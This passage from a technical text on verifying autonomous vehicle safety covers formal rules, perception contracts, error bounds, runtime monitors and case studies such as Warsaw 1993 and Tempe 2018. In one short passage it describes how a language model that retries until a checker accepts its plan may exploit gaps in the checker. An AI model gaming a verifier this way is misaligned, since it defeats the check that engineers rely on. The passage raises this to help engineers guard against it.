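The engineers can settle the conflicts by ranking the rules, with the one about people on top. The gap is dangerous because a program that receives no new command may continue with the old one, which may be "resume". Some rule languages hide such gaps. In Prolog, a logic programming language, a statement that the engine cannot prove counts as false. "No person in the path" therefore counts as true both when the camera network has detected an empty road and when it has reported nothing.

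The worst entry in the table passes both checks. With an ambulance behind and the camera network unsure, exactly one rule applies, and the shuttle drives on without knowing whether anyone is ahead. This does not violate G (person → ¬resume) either, since the network has reported no person. The requirement was too weak. It should have allowed "resume" only when the network positively reports a clear path:

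G (resume → clear)

No tool would have proposed this change. It takes an engineer who asks what "unknown" means on a road.

### Validating the rules and their vocabulary

Harper explains the limit of such proofs by distinguishing how to define a system from what system to define. Formal methods help with the first question. A proof that a module matches its specification stays valid for that version of the module, but the belief that the specification fits the world is a hypothesis that later observations may refute.

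The hypothesis can fail because a rule is wrong. The shuttle might stop for a pedestrian exactly as required and block the entrance that an ambulance needs. It can also fail because the world contains something the vocabulary lacks, such as a steward directing traffic on the campus on graduation day. If the steward stands in the road and waves the shuttle on, the module reports a person in the path and the shuttle never moves, which is a nuisance. If the steward stands on the kerb with a raised hand, the path is clear and the shuttle drives into the road that the steward has just closed, even though every proof about the module still holds. The facts may also be false, as when the camera network misses someone (see the section on connecting perception errors to control and rules).

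Harper recalls that early mobile robots with symbolic planners coped well in rooms with plain walls and simple blocks, but outdoors they stood still or ran into things. Their designers had unintentionally fitted the environment to the planners' vocabulary. The shuttle's operator can deliberately restrict the environment in the same way by suspending service on days when stewards direct traffic, if someone notices the need.

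To find gaps in the module's vocabulary, engineers can ride the route with human drivers, list everything the drivers respond to, and check which items the vocabulary lacks. It will probably lack a rope across the road or a police officer. Engineers can also run the module on recordings of human driving and examine each moment when the module and driver disagree. The fleet-number repair would fail this test within a day, because delivery vans have no fleet numbers.

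Test scenarios can also come from written sources. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a tool that turns traffic regulations into simulator scenarios, and SAFE, which reconstructs scenarios from accident reports. Accident reports are probably better for finding missing vocabulary, because they record things that regulators did not foresee. But most describe accidents involving human drivers, who would seldom misread a raised hand, so they may not cover errors that an automated vehicle would make.

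### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. The official Polish report, republished by the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes the exact braking logic.

Ground spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. They extended only if each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides turned faster than 72 knots. The engine reversers, which direct thrust forwards, required weight on both gears. These conditions exist because deploying either device in flight can cause a crash.

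The crew came in about 20 knots fast because other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind, and they held the right wing low against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 m from the start of the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, with 1,275 m of wet runway left. The logic released the spoilers and reversers only after the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes, which had a separate wheel-speed condition, began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

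The software did what its designers had specified. A requirement that spoilers extend only on the ground would be written G (spoilers → ground), with "ground" defined by the sensor conditions. The logic satisfied this requirement throughout the landing, along with the matching property that spoilers the crew has selected extend once "ground" is true. But for nine seconds the right wheels were on the runway while "ground" was false, and checking the logic against its own definitions could not have revealed that mismatch.

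A rough calculation suggests how much the delay mattered. The aircraft slowed by about 1.9 m/s² on average between the left gear touching down and the end of the runway. Had it slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed about 2,000 m to stop, and 2,030 m remained. That margin is too small to conclude that it would have stopped, especially on standing water, but even if it had not, it would have reached the end far more slowly.

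Harper sees no design flaw, because braking with the weight on one side could have swung the aircraft off the side of the runway, and the crew could have taken off again. This argument justifies withholding the wheel brakes better than withholding the spoilers, since the spoilers would probably have pushed the left gear down sooner. The official report names the crew's decisions as the cause, and adds that the design limited the use of the brakes and that the manual gave too little information about longer landing distances. It also says the crew could not override the lock on spoilers and reversers. Whoever was to blame, the designers had to balance two hazards, and they did so through their definition of "ground". That definition needed testing against a one-sided landing in a crosswind.

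### NASA's Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA handed control of its Deep Space 1 probe to an AI system called Remote Agent. A planner generated plans on board, the Executive carried them out, and a third module diagnosed faults. In 1997 a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the Executive with the model checker SPIN. The group's paper, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes one of the best-documented cases of a model checker finding a kind of error that later caused a real failure.

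The Executive ran many tasks at once. Each relied on certain conditions, such as a camera being switched on, and a background process called the daemon had to notice when a condition broke. The requirement was

G (broken → F informed)

so that whenever a condition breaks, the tasks that rely on it eventually find out. SPIN found this run:

1. The daemon checks all conditions and finds them in order.
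2. It sees that no new events have arrived, so it decides to sleep until the next signal.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition breaks and the signal goes out.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, having missed the signal, and the tasks carry on.

The error appears only if step 3 falls within a tiny interval. Tests rarely hit such an interval, whereas a model checker tries every order of events. The group found five errors in all, four of them caused by unlucky timing. The developers thought testing would probably have missed them.

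On the second day of the flight, Remote Agent failed to shut down the probe's ion engine on schedule. Two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The error had the same pattern as the one from 1997, but it was in code written after the 1997 check. It had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

The Ames group then searched the source code for the fault over a weekend, without being told where it was. One team picked about 700 suspicious lines. Another modelled them and used the group's translator, Java PathFinder, to pass the model to SPIN, which reproduced the deadlock. The result is slightly weaker evidence for the tool than it seems, because people on both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

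The 1997 effort took about twelve person-weeks to turn 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and one week to verify it. The searches took between half a second and 20 seconds. Keeping a hand-made model up to date therefore takes a lot of work, and the model can omit errors that are in the code. Havelund and colleagues never proved that their simplifications preserved every bug, although each error they found in the model was also in the code. The shuttle's engineers would do better to write the rules in a form that the checker reads directly, so they can repeat the check after each change.

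*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team tested the planner, which nobody model-checked, on variations of two planned missions. The tests covered every pair of settings, as SMIRK's did. New problems still turned up in early 1999. In most of them the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan within its time limit. The testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. One problem depended on an exact relation between three quantities, and tests of pairs cannot reliably find such problems.

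The team then identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a contingency procedure for those failures. Engineers who use a planner in a vehicle also need an estimate of how often it will fail, and a safe action for when it produces no plan.

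### Safe distances between vehicles

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that ordinary safety engineering covers failures of hardware and software but not bad decisions by software that works as designed. The Warsaw aircraft is an example of the latter. RSS aims to express the legal duty of care mathematically, so that engineers can prove that a car never causes an accident.

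The best-known rule sets the gap that a car must keep behind another:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − w² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car never brakes harder than b_max. A car with less than this gap must brake at b_min or more.

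Suppose the shuttle follows a van, both at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The required gap is

5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 m

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved this rule safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their invariant compares the points at which the two cars would stop, where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the rear and front cars and v₁ and v₂ their speeds:

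x₁ + v₁² / (2·b_min) ≤ x₂ + v₂² / (2·b_max)

The invariant is that if the rear car brakes at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car stops no further along the road than the front car. This holds initially because the cars start at a safe gap. While the gap is safe, the formula leaves enough room for the rear car to accelerate for the whole reaction time without breaking the invariant. Once the gap is too small, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder, so its stopping point cannot move forward. The front car brakes no harder than b_max, so its stopping point cannot move back. Each step therefore preserves the invariant, and the cars never collide.

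Like Fulton and Platzer's result, the proof applies to any controller that obeys the rule, including a learned one. It covers motion along the lane, in the same direction or head-on. Strauss and Mitsch assume that a car stops fully before it changes direction. They also derived specific controllers from the rule and translated them into Python by a method that preserves the proof.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of vehicle obligations, objected that RSS used equations of motion but did not state its rules in a logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. It offered a version of the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Strauss and Mitsch's proof answers much of the objection for motion along a lane.

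Choosing the numbers is harder. If the van brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the shuttle needs a gap of 12.35 m, and at 11.1 m it may hit the van. If the van runs into a wall and stops at once, the shuttle needs 17.35 m. Assuming harder braking makes the shuttle safer but slower, and other drivers will cut into a long gap. The proof establishes the form of the rule, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values, which determine how cautious it is, to discussion with regulators.

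For a person standing still, w is zero and the formula again gives a required distance of 17.35 m, which is more than the 17 m from which the braking controller must be able to stop. The distances differ because RSS lets the vehicle accelerate during its reaction time, whereas the safety case assumes that the shuttle holds a steady speed for the half second before the brakes take hold. The engineers need evidence for that assumption.

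The most serious objection is that RSS guarantees less than the shuttle's safety case needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a surrounded car cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car following its rules will not cause an accident. The shuttle's safety case counts everyone the shuttle hits, whoever is at fault. If someone steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead, the shuttle might not be to blame under RSS, but the collision still counts towards the limit of one in a million hours. Following RSS is good evidence about how the shuttle behaves towards other vehicles, but not about how often people will step out in front of it.

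### Traffic law as machine-checkable rules

Lawmakers wrote traffic law for human readers, and researchers have been translating it into logic piece by piece. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys this work, including temporal-logic versions of the rules for motorways (2020) and junctions (2022). Newer projects use logics that cover space as well as time, because rules about lanes and gaps are hard to state with yes-or-no facts alone. *MakSafe* (2026) presents a spatiotemporal framework for specifying and checking vehicle safety rules, and *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combines a spatiotemporal logic with model checking. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates natural-language traffic rules into Prolog.

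The translation requires decisions that the law leaves to drivers. For example, a campus rule might be "vehicles give way to people at the crossing". If "at" means standing on the crossing, the shuttle need not slow for someone about to step onto it. If "at" includes the kerb, the shuttle may wait indefinitely for people who are only waiting for a bus. A driver resolves this by watching which way people face. The translator must choose a definition, which becomes part of the safety case even though no legislature approved it. A lawyer and someone who knows the crossing should review such definitions, because a checker can only determine whether the module follows them.

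### Rules and plans written by language models

Language models can now draft formal rules and plans, and several research groups pair them with a checker that does not rely on the model. In this pattern, which Zheng and colleagues call "propose-verify-refine", the model proposes a plan, program or specification and the checker tests it. If the test fails, the checker returns a counterexample and the model tries again. The idea is older than language models. For example, compiler engineers can check each translated program against its source instead of proving the whole compiler correct. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar idea to driving, using a language model to make decisions and reachability analysis to keep them safe.

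The guarantee is strongest when people have fixed the rules and the model writes only the plan. Suppose a language model reads the morning's campus notices and proposes a route for the shuttle. A checker confirms that the route uses only approved roads and stays within 5 m/s beside parked vehicles. Even if the model is wrong about everything else, an accepted route obeys those two rules on the checker's map. If the map lacks scaffolding that workers put up overnight, the checker can accept a blocked route.

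When the model writes the rules themselves, the checker has less to compare them with. Zheng and colleagues warn that a generated specification can be consistent and still miss the intended requirement. Suppose a model renders "give way to people on the crossing" as

G (on_crossing → F yield)

The formula is well formed and contradicts nothing, but F means "eventually", so a shuttle that drives through the crossing and yields an hour later satisfies it. The correct version has no F. If the same model also writes the rule module from the same misreading, the checker will certify that the module satisfies the formula.

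Some safeguards take little effort. Engineers can use the checker to find a run in which the "if" part of a rule comes true, because a rule whose condition never occurs passes every test. They can also use it to generate short situations that the formula allows and forbids, and show these to someone who drives the route. A driver who can't read logic could still notice, for example, that the formula allows a shuttle to yield an hour late.

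A model that retries until a plan passes is in effect searching for whatever the checker accepts, so if the checker has a gap, the model may well find a plan that passes only because of it. Engineers should log how many attempts each accepted plan took and examine those that took many.

A checker also does not guarantee that a good plan will arrive. It may reject every proposal, or time may run out first, as it did for Remote Agent's planner on the ground. The shuttle then needs an action it can take without a plan. At 10 m/s that action is a manoeuvre, and the engineers need evidence that it is safe.

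## Connecting perception errors to control and rules

The proofs about the braking controller and the rule module start from the camera network's output, while the evidence about the network is a count of its errors. To connect the two, engineers measure how far the network's estimates are from the true values, set a bound that the error stays within with a known probability, and prove that the shuttle is safe whenever the error is within that bound. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the shuttle is safe with at least that probability.

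### Contracts between components

A contract pairs what a component assumes about its inputs with what it then guarantees about its outputs. The shuttle needs three:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight, dry weather or light rain, a person in open view | Reports the person by the time they are 17 m away, and from then on overestimates the distance by at most 1.5 m |
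| Braking controller | The camera network's guarantee, a speed of at most 10 m/s, brakes that deliver 5 m/s² | The shuttle stops at least 2 m from the person |
| Rule module | The network reports "clear" only when nobody is in the path | The shuttle never sets off towards a person |

Two components fit together if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next. Suppose a controller's proof assumes that the camera's error is at most 1.5 m. The proof applies if tests support a bound of 1.3 m, but not if they support only 1.6 m, because the error could then exceed 1.5 m.

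The 1.5 m is what makes it sound to start braking at an estimated 18.5 m. Let d be the true distance and d̂ the estimate:

- The camera contract gives d̂ ≤ d + 1.5.
- When d reaches 17 m, d̂ is therefore at most 18.5 m, so the controller is braking by then.
- Braking from a true 17 m leaves the 2 m of clearance.

As the person gets closer, the estimate stays below 18.5 m, so the controller keeps braking. The contract allows underestimates of any size, so the check on the controller has to cover estimates down to the lowest the network can output.

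The network and the controller must also use the same definition of "distance". If the network measures from a roof camera 1 m behind the front bumper, it can meet its contract exactly while the shuttle stops 1 m from the person instead of 2 m. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, the shuttle is 2 m closer when the estimate arrives, and the half second allowed for the brakes must include that time. Neither mistake would show up in a test of the network or a proof about the controller.

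The contract is stricter than the controller requires. The controller brakes fully for any estimate up to 18.5 m, so when the person is 10 m away the network could overestimate by up to 8.5 m without harm. The weakest sufficient assumption is that d̂ ≤ 18.5 whenever d ≤ 17. Engineers who test against this assumption won't reject the network for errors that don't affect safety.

### The probability of the joint result

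The proof rules out a stop closer than 2 m in every encounter in which its assumptions hold. Any such stop must therefore come from an encounter in which at least one assumption failed:

P(stops closer than 2 m) ≤ P(camera error exceeds its bound) + P(another assumption fails)

The probabilities add whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose 30,000 failure-free encounters support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the camera contract, and brake records support 10⁻⁵ for weak braking. The sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, or one breach in about 900 hours at ten encounters an hour. The operator wants no more than one collision in a million hours. Checking the controller more thoroughly wouldn't close that gap, because the controller's proof already contributes zero to the sum.

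The sum somewhat overstates the probability of a collision. If the network overestimates the distance by e metres, the shuttle stops 3.5 − e metres from a person standing still, so it touches them only when e reaches 3.5. The engineers could prove a second statement about contact alone and use the smaller probability that the error exceeds 3.5 m, but that statement would allow errors to use up the clearance that protects people who move.

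The rule module needs its own calculation because it acts on a single report. One missed image while the shuttle approaches a person delays braking by a tenth of a second, or 1 m, but one false "clear" while the shuttle waits can make it start moving. At ten decisions a second, the network makes 100 reports while a person stands in front of the shuttle for ten seconds. If each report is falsely "clear" with probability 10⁻⁴, independently, the shuttle starts moving in about 1% of such waits. The guarantee on the camera's reports to the rule module therefore has to cover a whole wait rather than a single image.

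### Bounding the error over a whole drive

Conformal prediction bounds one score at a time, but a proof about a moving vehicle requires a bound on the error at every step. One solution is to compute a separate bound for each step and add up the failure probabilities. A five-second encounter contains 50 images, so a 1% failure probability for the whole encounter leaves 0.02% for each image. A finite bound at that level requires at least 4,999 calibration encounters, compared with 99 for a single score at 1%, and it will probably be close to the largest error recorded at that step.

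Adding the failure probabilities of individual images greatly overestimates the risk because errors occur in runs. Suppose a 99% bound fails in one encounter in a hundred, and fails for all 50 images of that encounter. The probability of a failure during an encounter is then 1%, but the sum over its images is 50%.

Scoring each encounter by its largest error avoids this, and the earlier 1.3 m example did so. But one number then has to cover the whole drive, and an error that occurs only in a difficult spot inflates the bound everywhere. Geng and colleagues start from the observation that perception error often depends on where the system is, for example because a lidar beam reflects badly at one corner. Their method has four steps:

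1. Run many drives with the controller that will be used, and record the true and estimated states.
2. Divide the possible states into regions. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by combining and randomly altering them, chooses the boundaries.
3. Score each drive by its worst error inside each region, and compute a conformal bound for that region. The regions' failure probabilities must add up to the total allowed, here 5%.
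4. Run reachability analysis. At each step, the tool widens the estimate by the bound for whichever region the system is in.

The sum now covers a few regions instead of dozens of steps. The resulting sets contain the whole drive with probability at least 95%, by the same argument as for the shuttle.

Geng and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image and another controls the thrust. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. A network and a filter estimate its position relative to the track, and a simple hand-written rule steers. They compared the results with those of an earlier method that calibrates all time steps jointly but lets the bound vary only with time. For each method, the table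 shows the setting that produced the smallest sets.

| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a drive | 90 | 50 |
| Drives used to choose regions, set bounds and test | 500, 1,500 and 2,000 | 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Target coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage achieved, by region and by time | 95.2% and 94.2% | 97.5% and 94.6% |
| Total size of the reachable sets, by region and by time | 4.36 and 5.51 | 2.456 m² and 2.469 m² |
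| Verification time, by region and by time | 256 hours and 48 hours | 213 hours and 196 hours |

Coverage here is the share of test drives whose errors stayed within the bounds. With 2,000 test drives, chance could explain the small shortfalls below 95%.

For Mountain Car, the sets shrank by a fifth, though at five times the computing time. This gain depended on having enough regions, since with only two the sets were far larger than those of the time-based method. For the racing car, the sets barely shrank, and the proved distance from the wall rose from 19.8 cm to about 21 cm. Much of the computing time went on branching, because a set that includes states with different steering decisions has to be followed both ways. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to limit this. With at most 25 branches per step, verification took 49 hours but proved a distance of only 9 cm. With 100, it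 took 109 hours and proved 21 cm, and allowing more branches did not increase the distance.

Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate a distribution shift. The network had not trained on blurred images, but the calibration drives contained the same blur as the test drives. The experiment therefore supports the method for a network that performs worse than it did in training, but it did not test conditions that change after calibration. The 95% target is also far below what the shuttle needs. For an error probability of 10⁻⁴, split equally among seven regions, the method would need at least 69,999 calibration encounters, compared with 9,999 for a single score.

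### Perception contracts for landing an aircraft

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois makes the contract itself the thing to learn. A perception contract is a function M that maps each true state to a set of estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment considered, the real perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller could receive any estimate in M(x), the system would still meet its safety requirement.

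M must be wide enough for the perception system to conform to it, yet narrow enough for the proof to succeed. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) look for such an M while also restricting the set of environments. Their algorithm learns M from samples and runs reachability analysis. If some reachable states violate the requirement, it splits the set of starting states, drops the environments in which perception is worst, and learns M again.

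The case study is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 km out. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. The environment has two variables, the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm returned a set of lighting conditions with a contract that passes the correctness check. The set has an irregular shape that would have been hard to guess. When ambient light was close to normal, the sun at certain angles produced glare that hid the runway points and made perception fail, but perception worked at the same angles in dimmer light. In simulation, all 30 landings under the accepted conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions violated it. A similar set of conditions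 could become part of the shuttle's operating domain, for example by excluding a west-facing stretch of road in the hour before sunset.

The guarantee is weaker than the word "contract" suggests. The proof needs every estimate to lie in M(x), and the group asked for 90%. Its margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that with probability 1 − δ

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(−ln δ / 2n)

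For a margin of 1% and δ = 0.1%, this requires about 34,500 samples, and the group used 40,000. Measured conformance was 92.4%, and 98.6% along the 30 simulated landings. Each landing produced about 1,000 estimates, so an average of about 14 per landing fell outside the contract. One landing left the computed reachable set but still met the requirement. The proof's condition is therefore false on a typical landing, and the direct evidence for safety is the 30 successful landings, which support a failure rate below about 10%.

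*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, also from Mitra's group, applies a contract in reverse while the vehicle drives. A second model predicts the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were the true one. The shuttle's 18.5 m threshold is a fixed version of this correction, since braking at an estimated 18.5 m treats the person as though they were at 17 m.

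The group tested the correction on simulated cruise control with three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 combinations were safe when the controller received the true state. With learned perception, 45 of them ended in a collision or a lane departure, including every combination in fog or rain. In these simulations, the correction improved safety but did not guarantee it. It made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. The other 12 remained unsafe, and in each of them the true state lay outside the predicted set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

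### Error rates as probabilities

With an error bound of, say, 1.5 m, an error of 1.4 m counts as harmless and one of 1.6 m as a complete failure. Engineers can instead put the measured error rates into a model of the whole control loop and calculate how often the system causes harm.

The best-studied example is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It takes a camera image and estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and the 24-layer network from the analysis and put a table in their place. They sorted positions and headings into a few classes, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it mistook each class for another. For the three heading classes, the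 rates were:

| True class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model checker PRISM then combines the tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees from it. The size of the tables depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network, so the method would work equally well for a much larger network. Because the table entries are estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probability.

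Unlike the table, this calculation can show whether the network's errors make the system unsafe. One wrong steering command does little if the next image corrects it, but several errors in a row are dangerous. A network that misreads class 2 more than a third of the time may therefore still be usable.

Engineers can also use the error rates to design or restrict the controller. DeepDECS, an earlier method by Păsăreanu and colleagues, searches for a controller that meets a safety requirement given the measured rates, rather than checking an existing one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) restricts an existing controller on a simulated taxiing task in which a small robot stands in for the aircraft. The network returns a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the controller may take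 only actions that are safe for every position in the set. Raising that probability from 95% to 99.5% made the robot leave the taxiway less often, but also left it without a permitted action more often. The calculation counts having no permitted action as neither success nor failure, but a driverless vehicle would need a safe way to stop when that happens.

The perception error rates must be cautious for the safety result to be cautious. Cleaveland and colleagues checked their cautious estimates against 500 simulations of a car driving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m ahead, in which the car crashed 330 times. The intervals they calculated for the probability of safety from cautious rates always contained the observed value, while those calculated from plain measured rates never did.

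That is a fair test of the method, because a crash rate of 66% is easy to measure. But it gives little evidence of whether the method would be accurate at a rate of 10⁻⁷, where small errors in the model matter more. Cleaveland and colleagues also treated 181,000 images from only 500 drives as independent when they computed their intervals, so the true uncertainty is larger. They widened the intervals for other reasons, which may have hidden this.

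### Errors that persist

Most of these models draw the error at each step independently, although a network that misses a person in one image tends to miss them in the next.

Rare conditions make this simplification dangerous. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of encounters, and the shuttle's network misses a person in 90% of images then and in 1% of images in normal light. The average miss rate is 1.9%. Suppose also that five misses in a row lead to a collision.

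- **If the light changes at random with each image**, the probability of five misses is 0.0189⁵, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, well within the shuttle's target.
- **If the light stays the same throughout an encounter**, the probability is at least 0.01 × 0.9⁵, or 0.6%, which is about 59,000 times the target.

Both calculations use the same images and the same average. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this for TaxiNet by dividing the images into bright and dark ones and building a separate error table for each. It compares these tables with a pooled model that redraws the lighting at every step. Splitting by condition helps with causes that somebody has identified, but lighting categories miss other persistent causes, such as a coat that matches the wall behind the person wearing it. Scoring whole encounters covers those causes too,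 if the data includes them.

### Data that the controller changes

A perception network's errors depend on where the vehicle goes and how it moves, both of which the controller decides. Suppose engineers calibrate the shuttle's network while a human drives and brakes gently, but the learned controller brakes fully, which tips the nose down. If the network estimates distance from how low a person's feet appear in the image, the tilt makes the person seem further away because it moves the feet up. With the camera 2 m above the ground, a one-degree tilt turns a true distance of 17 m into an estimate of 20 m. That exceeds the 18.5 m threshold, so the controller could release the brakes just after applying them. The calibration data would not contain this error because the human braked gently.

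The cruise-control experiment may show the same effect. Of the 12 combinations that the correction could not make safe, nine used the same steering controller and none used the kinematic one, although the roads, weather and perception software were identical across controllers. Alternatively, the controllers may tolerate errors differently.

Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by recording every drive with the final controller. Doing this on a real campus requires a safety driver, and the recordings become out of date whenever the controller changes. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration data came from a robot without the restricted controller. They suggest alternating between calibrating and driving with the restricted controller, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

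### Information lost at the interface

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each object. In the cruise-control study, the score for a nearby car fell in rain and fog, but the controller received only the distance to that car, the distance from the lane centre and the heading angle. An estimate of 20 m therefore led to the same action in clear weather and in thick fog.

Passing the score along only partly solves the problem, because a score of 0.3 isn't a probability and the controller's proof can't use it. It is better for the network to report an interval, such as "between 16 and 22 m", so that the controller can act on 16 m. Similarly, the network can report "unknown" to the rule module. Both reports express uncertainty in a form that the receiving component's proof can use.

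### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, the perception system detected her in time, but the vehicle did not slow down for her.

The vehicle was travelling at 45 mph (about 20 m/s) when it first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and more than 100 m away. A vehicle with the shuttle's braking figures would stop from that speed in about 50 m. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path.

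*Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the classification changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the vehicle's path. This fits the NTSB's account if the software kept following the object but discarded its earlier positions. The prediction stage needed a continuous history of movement, and the perception stage supplied one only while the object's label stayed the same. A test that checked only whether the system detected the object would have passed in nearly every frame.

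The prediction stage also had a gap in its rules. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This is the rule module's missing-vocabulary problem, made worse by an unstable input.

The later connections also failed. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had determined that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking could not prevent it. The design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Based on the shuttle's figures, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed to about 31 mph.

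Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the investigators' preliminary findings, which include Uber's explanation that it limited the braking to reduce erratic behaviour. Too many false alarms from perception are one likely source of such behaviour. If they were the source here, the engineers restricted the brakes because the braking system could not tolerate the perception error rate, and they left the remaining risk to an operator whose attention nobody had established. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its system, had not guarded against inattention, and had switched off the car's own collision-avoidance system without fully replacing it.

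Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). This is useful evidence that the particular fault is gone. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence that the software would respond correctly to other people who behave in ways its designers did not expect.

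## Adding a runtime guard and judging what it is worth

Testing leaves the shuttle's camera network a factor of 1,000 short of its target, and a runtime guard can close part of that gap. A runtime guard is a separate mechanism that monitors the system in operation and blocks unsafe actions, corrects them or takes over control. The safety cages on the InnoCube satellite and in SMIRK were simple examples.

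### Handing over to a simpler controller

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted and a simple one that engineers can verify (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

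The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. The shuttle's simple controller just applies an emergency brake. Suppose this brake slows the shuttle at 7 m/s² on a dry road and takes half a second to respond, and that the monitor checks the distance d and the speed v ten times a second. It must hand over as soon as

d < 0.6v + v²/14 + 2

The first term is the distance traveled during the brake delay and the wait until the next check, the second is the braking distance, and the last is the clearance. At 10 m/s the threshold is 15.1 m. Inside that distance, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only while the controller commands full braking, and blocks any command to release the brakes before the shuttle stops.

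The emergency brake has to be stronger than the ordinary one. At 5 m/s² the threshold would be 18 m, but the learned controller may correctly wait until the person is 17 m away, so the monitor would sometimes override a controller that was working properly. But the stronger braking depends on the road. On a surface that allows only 5 m/s², the shuttle needs 15 m to stop after the handover and may hit the person.

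In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) state that the safety case for such a design must show that the monitor hands over before the system becomes unsafe, that the fallback then keeps it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback to fail. They regard how fast the system changes state as the key question. A chemical plant may allow minutes for the handover, while the shuttle covers the distance from 17 m to 15.1 m in a fifth of a second.

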